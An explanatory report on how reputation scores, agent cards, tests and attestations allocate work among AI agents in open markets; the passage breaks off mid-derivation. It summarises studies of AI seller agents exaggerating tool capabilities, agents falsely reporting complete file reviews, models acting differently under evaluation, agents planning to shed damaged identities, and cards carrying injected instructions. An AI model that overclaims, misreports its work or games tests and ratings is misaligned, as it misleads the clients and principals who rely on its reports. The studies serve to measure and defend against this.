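# Reputation scores for AI agents in decentralised task allocation: how they are initialised, updated and manipulated

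## How agents hire other agents without a coordinator

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to plan a job and carry it out with little human supervision. It can search, write, run code, call other software and, if its owner allows it, spend money. Some agents now pass parts of their work to agents that belong to strangers. To choose between these agents, the hiring agent can compare their reputation scores, which are numbers that summarise each agent's ratings or measured results. Online marketplaces have long scored human sellers in much the same way.

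In this report, a client is an agent that has a task and looks for another agent to do it. A provider is an agent that offers to do tasks for others. A principal is a person or organisation that controls one or more agents. The same agent can be both a client and a provider, either at different times or at once.

### One task from announcement to rating

Suppose a small importer has an agent for its paperwork, and a supplier sends a forty-page contract in Portuguese. The agent does not translate legal Portuguese well, so it enters the market as a client agent.

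An agent that wants to hire another first describes the task in a form that other programs can read, for example a legal translation of forty pages from Portuguese to English, due tomorrow, for at most twenty dollars. In some designs it announces the task to all agents and waits for offers. In others it searches for candidates itself. *AI Agent Discovery* (2026), a draft for an internet standard, uses "agent discovery" to mean finding another agent and learning enough about it to interact with it. Discovery can happen before a task begins, for instance from a fixed list, or partway through, when the agent detects that it needs help. The candidates may come from web addresses the hiring agent already has, or from a registry, a shared public record of agent identities and, in some designs, their ratings.

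If four candidates turn up, the client agent compares their descriptions, prices and scores and selects one, quite possibly without any person reviewing the choice. It sends the contract, and the provider agent returns a translation. The provider may have hired a proofreading agent, which would make it a client for that piece of the work.

The client agent then pays. One payment standard, x402, lets an agent pay in the same exchange of web messages in which it requests a service, so the client may pay before it has checked the translation. Finally, the client gives a rating, which is a report about one agent after one task, such as 85 out of 100. The next client that needs a contract translated can read this rating.

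### What a central scheduler provides

A company that runs all its own agents doesn't need reputation scores, because it can use a scheduler, a program that lists every agent, assigns each job and logs the result. If an agent keeps failing, the operator removes it, and the agent cannot come back under another name because the operator assigns the names. If two parts of the system give conflicting reports about whether a job was finished, someone checks the log and decides.

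An open market has no such log. Its ratings come from participants, who have their own interests and may rate tasks that never took place. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) calls the model that agent markets are moving towards "permissionless", meaning that agents can register and trade without authorisation from a central operator. Expelling a dishonest agent achieves little if it can register again.

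Disputes are harder still, because a market without a referee has nobody to order a refund when the importer calls the translation useless and the provider's principal calls it fine. The importer can leave a bad rating and go elsewhere. A reputation score therefore has to replace much of what a company gets from keeping records, controlling who takes part and settling disputes, and it has to rely on evidence from the interested parties.

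### The Contract Net protocol

Giving out work by announcement and bid is much older than language models. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) described how networked computers could share tasks this way with no global control. It addressed what Smith called the "connection problem", in which a computer with a task must find the most suitable idle computer while idle computers look for suitable tasks.

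A computer, or node, that has a task to assign is the manager for that task. It monitors the work and processes the result, while another node, the contractor, carries out the task. Any node can play either role, and a contractor can split its task and give the pieces to other nodes, becoming the manager of those pieces.

Smith illustrated the protocol with a simulated network of sensors that maps vehicle traffic. Node 25 has computing power but no sensors, and it broadcasts a task announcement with four parts:

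- a short description of the task, here the gathering of signals, with node 25's own position
- the conditions for bidding: a node must have a sensor and must be in area A
- the information that a bid has to contain, namely the bidder's position and the name and type of each of its sensors
- a deadline.

Sensor nodes that meet the conditions rank the announcements they have received by distance, since a nearby manager is easier to communicate with. Just before the deadline, each node bids to the nearest manager. Node 42 bids with three sensors, and node 25 awards it a contract for two of them, based on coverage of its area and a mix of sensor types. Node 42 then reports its results. Managers and bidders each choose by their own criteria, which a scheduler with a single ranking of workers would not allow.

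This arrangement has no central node that can become a bottleneck, and no single failure can stop all bidding. A new node can join by listening to announcements and submitting bids, without first telling the others that it exists. Smith also left out the central notarising of contracts used in an earlier system, which reduced the number of messages.

All of this assumes that a manager can believe a bid, because Smith's nodes cooperate on one problem. An open agent market cannot assume this. When a contractor fails, the manager notices and announces the task again, but this is meant to handle breakdowns rather than fraud. None of the specification's ten message types for sharing out and doing work is a rating. Smith comes closest to using past dealings in a footnote, which remarks that a manager might guess which nodes to address from their answers to earlier announcements.

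Two of the protocol's lesser-known messages are closer to present practice than the open auction. An idle node can send a "node available" message to advertise what it can do, then wait for work. A manager that has already chosen a node can send a "directed award", which offers the contract to that node alone, and the node can refuse.

### The agent card

The modern counterpart of the "node available" message is the agent card, a machine-readable file in which a provider agent describes its own skills and how to reach it. The card is part of Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol for communication between agents that Google released in April 2025. A provider normally publishes its card at a standard address on its own web domain, so any client that knows the domain can find it.

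*We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) lists the fourteen fields of a card in version 1.0 of the protocol and marks those that contain natural language for a model to read. The table below combines this list with the descriptions in Google Cloud's developer reference, *Package lf.a2a.v1*.

| Field | Required? | Free text? | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| name | yes | yes | a readable name, such as "Recipe Agent" |
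| description | yes | yes | the agent's purpose |
| skills | yes | yes | a list of what the agent can do |
| supportedInterfaces | yes | no | addresses and protocol versions, in order of preference |
| version | yes | no | the version of the agent |
| capabilities | yes | no | optional protocol features, such as streaming |
| defaultInputModes | yes | no | kinds of media the agent accepts |
| defaultOutputModes | yes | no | kinds of media it returns |
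| provider | no | yes | the organisation behind the agent |
| documentationUrl | no | no | a link to further documentation |
| securitySchemes | no | no | ways for a client to prove its identity |
| securityRequirements | no | no | what a client needs in order to make contact |
| signatures | no | no | cryptographic signatures over the card |
| iconUrl | no | no | a link to an icon |

Despite its name, the "capabilities" field describes technical features of the connection. The tasks an agent can do, such as translating a contract, go under "skills". Each skill must have an identifier, a name, a description and a set of tags, and it may have example requests. The description and tags can be minimal. A sample card from the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol, has one skill, with the description "Say hi." and the single tag "sample".

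A client agent requests a provider's card, puts the card's free-text fields into the input of its language model, and lets the model decide whether to hire the provider. The model has little other information. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, points out that the protocol attaches no fixed meaning to skills, so a client must match tasks to agents using either a model's judgement or a table written by the client's developer. The protocol also has no standard registry, and it leaves payment to other protocols.

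A publisher can sign its card. A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular cryptographic key published the card and that nobody has altered it since. Ghumare stresses that the client must decide separately whether the organisation behind that key deserves any work. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues note that a correctly signed card may still contain deceptive claims.

### Tags, scores and identities

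A capability tag names a skill that an agent has or a task needs, sometimes with a weight from 0 to 1. The importer's task might need "legal-translation" and "portuguese", and a provider might advertise "legal-translation" with a weight of 0.9. In A2A, tags are keywords without weights. Unless somebody has tested the agent, a tag is the provider's own claim.

A reputation score is based on other people's experience or on measurement. The simplest score is an average, so a provider rated 90, 70 and 95 has a score of 85.

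Clients use tags to decide whether an agent can do a kind of task, and scores to judge whether it has done its work reliably. They need both because an agent that earned a score of 96 by captioning photographs may handle contracts badly, and an agent with the right tags may deliver half of its translations late. A score is most useful when it covers the same kind of task as the tag, though it is then based on fewer ratings.

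A new agent has no record to be judged by, which is known as the cold start problem. If every client hires the provider with the highest score, nobody hires the newcomer, so nobody rates it and it stays without a score, even if it translates contracts better than anyone else in the market.

Scores attach to identities, and where identities cost almost nothing, a principal can abuse them in two main ways. The first is to secretly control many identities, known as Sybil identities, and use them to inflate a score. For example, if an honest client gives a bad translation agent 20 out of 100, the agent's principal can register fifty more identities that each give it 100, raising the average to 98. The second is whitewashing, which means dropping an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one. A provider whose score has fallen to 31 after several failed contracts can register again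 and look like any other beginner. This makes the cold start problem harder to solve, because anything a market does to give beginners a chance also helps returning cheats.

### How far such markets exist in 2026

*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) classifies economies of AI agents by whether they arose intentionally or spontaneously, and by how permeable the boundary is between them and the human economy. Agents in the markets of 2026 pay with stablecoins, which are digital tokens that hold a fixed value against a currency such as the dollar. These markets are therefore permeable, and a bad hire costs somebody real money.

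PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026) reports that the cryptocurrency exchange OKX launched a marketplace on 30 June 2026 where agents hire each other and settle payments by themselves. It opened to developers after a private trial with fifty early firms, according to Ramesh's *Crypto Exchange unveils marketplace where AI agents can hire each other* (2026). The marketplace is only partly decentralised, because OKX backs it and plans to run its own anti-fraud checks.

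No company acts as coordinator in the registries that follow ERC-8004, a standard for recording agents and their ratings on public blockchains (ledgers that many computers maintain together). The standard went live on Ethereum, one such blockchain, on 29 January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every registration on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026 and reports 173,473 identities. Zhang and colleagues report that the number had passed 550,000 by October, but their figure comes from the tracking site 8004scan, which may not cover the same blockchains.

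The number of registered identities is a poor guide to the number of working agents. Xiong and colleagues found that 3% of identities on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description file that listed at least one service. That is roughly 12,000 of the 173,473 identities. The number of working agents may be lower still, because a listed service may not respond to clients. On Ethereum, 53% of identities had no link to a description file. Among those that gained a link after registration, 92% did so within a day, so an identity that goes for long without a link will probably never get one.

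Much of the registration happens in bulk. On Ethereum, 446 batch transactions created 15,607 identities, nearly half of that blockchain's total. Platforms also register identities for others. An account that the study links to a platform called Nookplot received 6,975 identities on Base and transferred almost all of them to different addresses.

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues found even fewer agents on the open web. They probed 36.1 million domains for agent cards and found 310 valid ones, about one per 116,000 domains. The search would have missed cards that companies keep on private networks or list only in catalogues, so it measures only how many agents a stranger can find at the standard address, not how many use the protocol.

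Payment figures suggest far more activity. Zhang and colleagues cite a Coinbase figure of more than 160 million x402 payments in the year before June 2026. But an x402 payment can be for a single web request, and the seller may be an ordinary data service, so the total does not show how often one agent hired another. The work itself leaves little trace on a blockchain. Xiong and colleagues had every registration and rating, but they could not observe most of the tasks and had to rely on the claims in the agents' descriptions.

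## Testing what an agent says it can do

Suppose the importer's agent finds two providers whose cards both list legal translation from Portuguese. One translates 92% of contracts correctly and the other 55%, but the agent cannot see these figures. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) argues that an open agent market will lose its reliable providers when clients cannot tell them from unreliable ones. The argument comes from the economist George Akerlof, who in 1970 described markets in which sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. The usual example is the used car market, where a bad car is called a lemon.

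### Why reliable agents may leave the market

A client that cannot tell the two kinds of provider apart can only trust each one as much as the average, which is 73.5% if half the providers are of each kind. Both kinds then earn what a 73.5% provider would earn, although the better one spends more on a strong model, careful prompts and testing. The better provider is therefore better off cutting its spending or taking its work elsewhere. Either way the average falls, and any provider still above it faces the same choice.

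The better provider cannot distinguish itself by describing itself more persuasively. If one way of wording a card earned more trust than any other, every provider would adopt it, including the weak ones, because wording is easy to copy, and clients would learn nothing from it.

In Mittal's model, a false claim brings a gain, g, which is the extra work and higher fees a weak provider gets when clients think it is strong. Some of this gain is immediate, because clients use declared tags to select agents. Keeping up the false claim also has a cost, c, which might include repeated attempts at a test, a lost deposit, or lost business once clients complain. Providers do better by making honest claims when c is greater than g. Checks must also cost honest providers less than the extra trust is worth, or those providers will skip them.

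This is theory, and Mittal reports no measurements of a real market. A small simulation without language models illustrates the algebra, using the 92% and 55% reliabilities above, which Mittal chose by hand. The reliability clients got fell to 55% within a few rounds when claims were free, but stayed near 92% when c was one and a half times g.

The formal model also assumes that each provider knows how good it is, but by Mittal's own account, language models judge their competence poorly. An agent may therefore overclaim (advertise a skill that it lacks or overstate how well it performs) without intending to deceive. A penalty does little against sincere mistakes until the agent's principal notices the losses, whereas a test can catch both sincere and deliberate overclaims.

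### What sellers write when they compete

If the lemons argument is right, every seller will exaggerate as far as it helps them. Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Toolflation* with ten Amazon data tools and ten Instagram data tools from the Apify store, a shop for programs that collect data from websites. For each platform they fixed 30 targets (products or accounts) and 12 fields, such as price or follower count, and asked for every field of every target, which gave 360 questions per platform.

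Before the market opened, they ran every tool on every target, so they knew which tools could answer which questions. On Amazon, the best tool could answer 92% of the questions and the next best 83%, while four, including a database of seller contacts, could answer none. A buyer that chose at random would succeed 28% of the time on Amazon and 35% on Instagram.

The buyers were two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. For each question, a buyer saw ten tool descriptions of up to 300 characters, in random order, and picked one tool. A seller agent wrote each tool's description. It could see the vendor's original description, the inputs the tool accepts and one real record of the tool's output. It could also see its rivals' current descriptions and how often buyers had picked each tool in the last round. Its instructions were to get its tool selected more often in the next round,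 and they did not mention honesty or exaggeration.

The sellers could rewrite their descriptions nineteen times. Each market had ten sellers, all running on the same model. Combining five seller models, two platforms and two buyers made twenty markets.

Tang and colleagues call a claim unsupported if a description promises a field that is missing from the output record the seller was shown. The table gives the number of unsupported claims per description in the final round and the most capable tool's share of choices at the end.

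| Seller model | Unsupported claims, Amazon | Unsupported claims, Instagram | Best tool's share, Amazon | Best tool's share, Instagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (vendors' own text) | 0.5 | 0.0 | 63% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.8 or less | 0.8 or less | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.6 | 0.1 | 49% | 65% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 47% | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.7 | 0.5 | 21% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4.7 | 3.3 | 11% | 16% |

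Under every model, the descriptions came to promise more fields, including some that the tool returned for fewer than half of the targets. Gemini 3.8 Flash made unsupported claims much more often than the other models, and about half of what its descriptions claimed had no support in the record. Its sellers also copied their most popular rivals until the descriptions read alike. The buyers then chose the first tool listed for 61% to 79% of the questions, which was close to choosing at random because the list order was random.

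Buyers' success rate in those markets fell from 89% to about 30% on Amazon, and from 77% to 40% on Instagram. Between 25% and 40% of choices went to tools that could answer fewer than 10% of questions. The database of seller contacts won customers only in rounds when its description presented it as a product tool.

With the other four models as sellers, buyers' success never ended more than seven points below where it began. In eleven of the sixteen markets it ended higher, because a list of the fields that a tool returns helps a buyer choose. The best tool still often lost customers to other capable tools. Its share of choices is an average over two buyers, which sometimes differed sharply. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the seller on Amazon, for example, the best tool ended with 90% of Claude Code's choices and 8% of Codex's.

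The results only partly support the lemons argument. Exaggerating benefited sellers in this market, but four of the five models showed restraint, and only that restraint protected buyers. It is not guaranteed in a market, because each vendor chooses its own model and writes its own instructions. In shorter reruns on Amazon, adding one sentence that asked sellers to claim only fields their tool returns made Gemini 3.8 Flash's exaggeration mild. Telling sellers that their revenue depended entirely on being selected made it worse. No market mixed models, so the experiment does not show what a single heavy exaggerator would gain among nine restrained rivals.

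Tang and colleagues deliberately withheld reputation data, including vendor names and usage counts, so that only the descriptions could influence buyers' choices. The study therefore does not test whether reputation scores would have helped the buyers. The researchers propose that the platform publish, with each tool's description, a record of the fields the tool has returned. A store that runs the tools has such records, but a blockchain registry does not, because the work happens outside it.

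### Self-ratings and reports of finished work

Some systems ask candidates to rate themselves for a task. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, tried this in a simulated company, where a coordinating agent had to send a software contract worth $180,000 a year to a legal agent, a commercial agent or a generalist for review. The contract had three planted defects. The worst was a clause on where data may be stored, which looked harmless unless the reader knew the company's policy, and only the legal agent could look that up.

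The coordinating agent bypassed the legal agent in 149 of 240 runs (62.1%), which Ma and colleagues count as misrouting. The legal agent caught the key clause in 84.1% of its reviews, compared with 35.4% for the generalist, but it received 37.9% of the work while the generalist received 57.1%.

To measure overclaiming, Ma and colleagues converted each self-rating of low, medium or high to 0.33, 0.66 or 1. They subtracted the score the same model had earned in the same role when it reviewed the contract alone. The commercial agent overrated itself by 0.148 on average. The generalist's average gap was about zero.

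So the agent that took most of the misrouted work was not, on average, overclaiming, and speed seems to have mattered more. The review was due in twelve hours, and the experiment's design pushed the legal agent to give a realistic estimate of several days and mention its backlog. Relaxing the coordinator's deadline cut misrouting by 56.7 percentage points. An accurate self-rating also doesn't show whether an agent has the documents a task needs. These results come from one contract, in a setting built to tempt the coordinator, so the 62.1% is not an estimate of how often real clients choose badly.

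An agent can also overstate what it has done. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models five jobs that involved reviewing a set of files, such as a security audit of a billing service. They asked each agent to report the scope of its review, then compared the report with a log of what the agent had opened. A file counted as read if even one line unique to it had reached the agent.

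Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. Of those incomplete runs, 80.4% ended in a misleading report. The agent claimed a complete review in 52.8% of the incomplete runs and did not disclose the gap in another 27.5%. The share of incomplete runs that ended in a misleading report ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, while agents that had opened every file missed 32.4%.

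The study measures false reports of finished work rather than false claims about skills. Such reports still matter for testing, because a client that marks a test by reading the provider's own summary will often mark it too high. The rates may not carry over to other work, since Smyth and colleagues built the five jobs to demand thorough reading, and simpler collections of files did not reliably produce false reports.

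When Smyth and colleagues required six of the models to delegate parts of the review, the agents covered more files. But they still did not disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of the reviews that remained incomplete, depending on the model.

### Checking the wording of a card

The wording of an agent's card can decide whether it gets the job. In *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026) had two older models choose an agent to book flights. When the wording changed but the service stayed the same, the models chose one card in between 84% and 98% of selections. A market might therefore screen cards before any client's model reads them.

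Guirao Aguilera and colleagues built such a checker and tried it on the 310 cards from their survey of the web. Two people first read every card and judged 282 benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The suspicious cards may inflate their claims, slip in instructions to the client's model, or hide where a link leads.

The checker first confirms that a card has the required fields. It then applies fixed rules to find signs such as odd characters, misleading links and unsupported superlatives. Finally, a language model with no tools or memory reads the card and gives a verdict. The researchers tested this last step with nine models, using the real cards and 600 altered cards, each made by adding one manipulation to one of 60 benign cards.

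| Judge model | Untrusted real cards flagged (of 28) | Benign real cards flagged (of 282) | Altered cards detected (of 600) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3% | 5.0% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100% | 28.4% | 92.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 25.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 45.7% | 88.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 85.7% | 17.0% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 82.1% | 0.7% | 68.8% |
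| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.4% | 44.0% | 64.2% |
| Phi-4 14B | 100% | 46.5% | 56.8% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 96.4% | 14.9% | 33.7% |

False alarms matter here because most cards are benign. GPT-5.5 flagged 39 real cards, 14 of them wrongly. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 untrusted cards but also flagged about 129 benign ones. A market that excluded every card Haiku flagged would lose nearly half of its honest providers. On a third set of 260 invented cards, detection ranged from 25.8% to 92.3% depending on the judge model, so a client that relies on such a checker needs to know which model it uses.

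Both the human labels and the checker's verdicts are based on the card's text. A provider whose validly signed card plainly says "translates Portuguese contracts" will pass whether or not it can translate anything, so someone has to examine its work to find out.

### Evidence attached to the claim

Mittal proposes several checks that together could leave an agent worse off for making a false claim. The first is to attach evidence. A card would state how often the agent performs a skill correctly, and on which benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), instead of just listing the skill. Mittal's example is an agent that summarises indemnification clauses with a reliability of about 0.91. Its card would give the benchmark's size and date and the version of the agent tested. It would also include a warning that accuracy falls on documents longer than about 8,000 tokens (roughly 6,000 English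 words), which the importer's forty pages might well exceed.

The A2A card has no fields for any of this, but a provider could add them without affecting clients that ignore them. The format would have to stay small. Mittal recalls that elaborate schemes from the 2000s for describing web services never caught on because they required too much formality.

The provider does most of the work, since it has to run the evaluation and publish enough detail for others to repeat it. An accuracy figure of 0.91 with no evidence behind it is as easy to invent as any other claim, and the card checker described above flags such figures as a warning sign. The full log of a test is therefore much more useful than a summary, particularly one that the agent wrote.

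Genuine evidence can mislead too. A provider may run five benchmarks and publish only the best result, or choose a benchmark that resembles the easier part of its work. A new provider may have no evidence to publish.

### Test tasks with known answers

A client can also test a provider directly. Before awarding the real contract, the client sends a task whose answer it already knows and checks the reply. According to Mittal, this requires at most one extra call for each new pairing of provider and task type.

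One call is far too few to test an agent's accuracy. Suppose the client wants to accept agents that are right 90% of the time and reject those that are right 70% of the time. On a single task, the weaker agent has a 70% chance of passing. With more tasks, the client can set a pass mark and use the binomial distribution to calculate the chance of accepting the weaker agent or rejecting the better one. The distribution gives the probability of any number of correct answers when every task is equally hard and independent of the others.

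| Test tasks | Pass mark | A 90% agent fails | A 70% agent passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% | 70% |
| 10 | 9 | 26% | 15% |
| 20 | 17 | 13% | 11% |
| 41 | 34 | 5% | 5% |

Keeping both error rates to 5% takes 41 tasks. The number rises when the agents' success rates are closer, and telling a 90% success rate from an 85% one takes over 400 tasks at the same error rates.

The importer offered $20 for forty pages, or 50 cents a page. At that rate, giving one candidate 41 one-page tests costs $20.50, slightly more than the job, and testing all four costs $82. That makes sense for a client that will send hundreds of contracts, but not for one with a single contract to translate. One-page tests would also fail to detect an agent that does well on short texts but loses track in long ones.

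The test also needs a marker. A program can check a sum or a date, but a legal passage has many acceptable translations, so another language model will probably have to mark them. Mittal warns that agents with similar training tend to fail on the same inputs in the same way. A marker trained similarly to the provider may therefore accept the provider's mistakes.

Providers can beat tests in other ways. If a client reuses its tasks, the answers may leak. Smyth and colleagues note that a model may behave differently when it infers that somebody is evaluating it, so test tasks need to look like ordinary work.

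An agent that fails can also retake the test. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks passes the 41-task test about once in 22 attempts, so a principal that enters 22 such agents under separate identities can expect about one to pass. Whether the need for repeated attempts deters false claims depends on who pays for them. If clients pay for test tasks as they would for normal work, a weak provider earns money on every failed attempt, and the test adds nothing to the cost of a false claim. Charging the provider for each attempt would raise that cost, but it would also burden honest newcomers.

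### Attestation by a third party

If a hundred clients each test the same provider, they do the same work a hundred times. They can avoid this with an attestation, a third party's signed statement of the results of testing the provider, which the provider can show to every client. At the prices above, one $20.50 test shared by a hundred clients costs each of them about 20 cents.

Ma and colleagues offer limited evidence that attesting to agents' abilities improves task allocation. In one version of their contract experiment, the coordinating agent also received a list of each candidate's attested abilities, and misrouting fell from 23 of 30 runs to 16 of 30. The coordinator still chose wrongly in more than half the runs, despite having reliable information. It received the list as ordinary text, which a model under pressure to meet a deadline can easily overlook.

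Clients now have to trust the tester instead of the provider. Mittal answers that a tester should publish the benchmark, the random seed that fixed the choice of tasks, and the full transcript, so that others can repeat the test. A public log would hold all attestations, as one already does for website certificates, so that anyone could look for false ones. The tester could also post a stake, money that it loses if a repeat test shows that it inflated a result. Clients can also compare the tester's figures with how the agents perform on the clients' own tasks, and discount a tester whose figures are regularly too high.

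These measures leave gaps. A tester and a provider can collude profitably until enough clients have had bad results to notice. Repeating a test costs money, so perhaps nobody will do it. A log exposes invented results but not a biased choice of tasks. Providers can also practise for any test that anyone can repeat. If the tester keeps its tasks secret to prevent this, clients again have to trust its results without being able to check them.

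Mittal's design does not depend on honest testers, because a client that trusts none of them can run its own tests, at the higher price, and learn from the results.

### Expiry dates

A test shows only how an agent performed on the day it was tested. The provider can later replace the model behind the agent, perhaps with a cheaper one, without updating the card. Mittal therefore gives every claim and attestation an expiry date, thirty days in the example above, after which clients discount it or ask for a new test. A version change cancels earlier evidence immediately.

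A provider that renews a 41-task test every thirty days completes about 500 test tasks a year for a single skill. This is manageable for a busy agent but too much for one that works only occasionally. A longer period between tests reduces the workload, but people may be misled by outdated results for longer.

The rule about versions works only if the provider reports the change. Providers write the version on their own agent cards, and one that wants to keep a good test result has a reason not to update it.

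An agent that hires other agents can also get worse because they change, even if it stays the same. If a task passes through three agents that are each right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent, the final result is right only about 61% of the time. A test of the first agent covers only the helpers it used during the test. Between tests, a client can detect a decline only from the results of real work.

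## Setting a newcomer's first score

A client that compares agents by score has to decide how to treat one that has just registered. The newcomer may have passed a test, but no client has rated its work, so any score the market gives it is a guess. The choice of score also affects established agents, because one with a bad record can re-register under a new identity and receive the newcomer's score, a practice called whitewashing.

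### What an agent gains by starting again

An obvious choice is a neutral default. Qi and colleagues' task-allocation system, for example, starts every agent at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose an agent's score has fallen to 0.35 because it translates only 35% of contracts correctly. It makes a profit of $2 per job, and clients send it four jobs a week but would send it ten if it had a newcomer's score of 0.5. If it registers under a new name, it might win six extra jobs in the first week, four in the second and two in the third, as its bad work pulls the new score down. Those twelve jobs bring in $24 of profit. If registration costs $1, the agent gains $23, and re-registering every three weeks would gain it about $400 a year.

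Let W(s) be the profit that an identity with score s can expect from future work, and let k be the cost of registering. Whitewashing is profitable whenever W(new) − k is greater than W(damaged). To prevent this for every agent, W(new) must be no greater than W(worst) + k, where "worst" is the lowest possible score. If registration is almost free, a new identity must not be worth more than the most damaged one. W(new) depends on the work that clients give to newcomers, so changing the displayed score has no effect if clients ignore it.

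A generous starting score also gives good agents less reason to stay honest. An agent with a high score that takes a payment and delivers nothing loses W(good) − W(new) + k, and this loss shrinks as newcomers get better treatment. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) builds this comparison into a mathematical model. It describes a reputation by both its score and the amount of evidence behind it, since 0.9 from five ratings attracts less work than 0.9 from five hundred. The paper also proves that, other things being equal, a cheat with a valuable record loses at least as much from having to start afresh as from keeping its identity with one more bad rating. An agent with a bad record, however, can escape it by starting afresh.

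Language models readily produce plans to escape a bad score this way. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) simulated a market with ten sellers and ten buyers, all using the older model GPT-4o. They told the sellers only to maximise profit, and questioned them about their plans before they acted. They detected an intention to shed a damaged identity in 63.4% of cases, and an intention to exploit the period before ratings appear in 43.4%. But buyers in this market bought everything on offer, whatever the seller's ratings, so a new identity brought no extra sales. The results show that GPT-4o can produce the strategy, but not that it can work out when the strategy is profitable.

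### Other ways to start

Every alternative to the neutral default moves the cost to somebody else and creates its own opportunity for abuse.

| Starting rule | Who bears the cost | Abuse it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral default, such as 0.5 | clients, who hire some returning cheats | whitewashing by any agent below the default |
| Zero | honest newcomers, who get little work | fake first ratings and the purchase of old identities |
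| Prior distribution | newcomers or clients, depending on how clients treat uncertainty | mass registration, if clients favour unknown agents |
| Entry fee | newcomers, especially poor ones | cheating by principals rich enough to keep paying |
| Stake | every agent, because its money is tied up | false complaints, if the accuser receives the stake |
| Probation on small tasks | newcomers, and clients who check their work | good work on small tasks, then theft on a large one |
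| Sponsorship | the sponsor if the newcomer fails, and the newcomer if it pays for the favour | sale of endorsements, or sponsorship of one's own identities |

Starting everyone at zero satisfies the rule about damaged identities but may shut newcomers out. In Gatta and colleagues' model, clients send no work to an agent whose record has no depth, so newcomers must be given a small positive depth to get any work. *Anduin* (2026) recommends providers to a buyer through other buyers who share some of its providers, and a newcomer has no rating until one of those buyers has hired it. *Internet 3.0* (2025) instead proposes a ranking formula that guarantees every agent a small positive rank, even with no past calls. Each identity gets this minimum rank, so a principal with fifty identities receives it fifty times.

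A prior distribution can distinguish an agent known to be average from one whose ability is unknown. The simplest prior treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely before the agent attempts any tasks. After s successes in n tasks, the expected success rate is (s + 1)/(n + 2), which is 0.5 for a newcomer and 0.36 for an agent with 7 successes in 20 tasks. The distribution also gives a cautious estimate, which the agent's true success rate exceeds with 95% probability. This estimate is 0.05 for the newcomer and 0.21 for the other agent.

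If a client ranks agents by the cautious estimate, the agent with 7 successes in 20 therefore has no reason to re-register. An agent that has failed all three of its tasks would still gain slightly, because its cautious estimate is 0.01. If clients rank by an equally optimistic estimate to give unknown agents a chance, the newcomer gets 0.95, and agents gain more from whitewashing than under the neutral default.

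A fee raises k directly. In the example above, a $24 fee would stop the whitewashing, but every honest newcomer would pay it too. Zhang and colleagues explain that a new provider in AgentValve pays a non-refundable fee equal to the amount of trust it starts with.

A stake can be larger than an entry fee because an honest agent eventually gets the stake back. Suppose an agent could steal everything it handles, earns a 20% fee for honest work, and loses 5% of any money it has to tie up. Under Gatta and colleagues' formula, the stake must be about 84% of the value handled, or $16.84 for a $20 contract, to make theft no more profitable than a single period of honest work. This calculation leaves out future income and the cost of doing the work. Honest agents must tie up the same money, and in the model a larger stake never makes an identity worth more to its owner.

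Someone also has to decide when an agent loses its stake. In *ERC-8004*, a public discussion of the registry standard, a contributor argued against building in a deposit because a deposit would not make most applications secure enough without a way to verify work or settle disputes. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) lists higher stakes, restricted test environments and demonstration tasks as ways to admit newcomers, and says nobody has yet established the best balance by experiment.

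### Why newcomers pay when names are free

Friedman and Resnick (2001) proved in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* that no arrangement can fully combine treating newcomers well with deterring cheats.

In their model, players are paired at random in every period, and each player either cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, they get 1 each, and if both cheat, they get 0. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. At the end of each period, a fraction α of the players leaves and the same number of newcomers arrives. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but a player who takes a new name looks exactly like a newcomer.

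When players cannot change their names, a simple convention is enough to sustain cooperation. Players cooperate with everyone except those who broke the convention in the last period. Cheating raises a player's payoff by 1 now and lowers it by 2 in the next period, so a cheater loses overall unless it is likely to leave before then.

This convention fails when names are free, because a cheat can return as a newcomer and find partners who cooperate. Players could in theory prevent this by threatening to stop cooperating forever once anybody cheats, but a single typing error or malicious player would then end all cooperation. Friedman and Resnick therefore assumed that players occasionally make mistakes, and looked for conventions that survive them.

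The one they found is "paying your dues". Newcomers cooperate with established players, who sometimes cheat them in return. Anyone who breaks the convention has to return under a new name and pay dues again. In a large population with very few mistakes, the calculation runs as follows:

1. A player who cheats when it should cooperate gains 1.
2. It is still in the game in the next period with probability 1 − α.
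3. If it then meets an established player who is collecting dues, it gets −1 instead of 1. If it meets a newcomer, it gets 1 instead of the 2 it could have had by collecting dues itself. Its average loss is 2(1 − α) + α, or 2 − α.
4. If established players collect dues with probability q, the expected loss is q(1 − α)(2 − α). To make this at least 1, q must be at least 1/((1 − α)(2 − α)).

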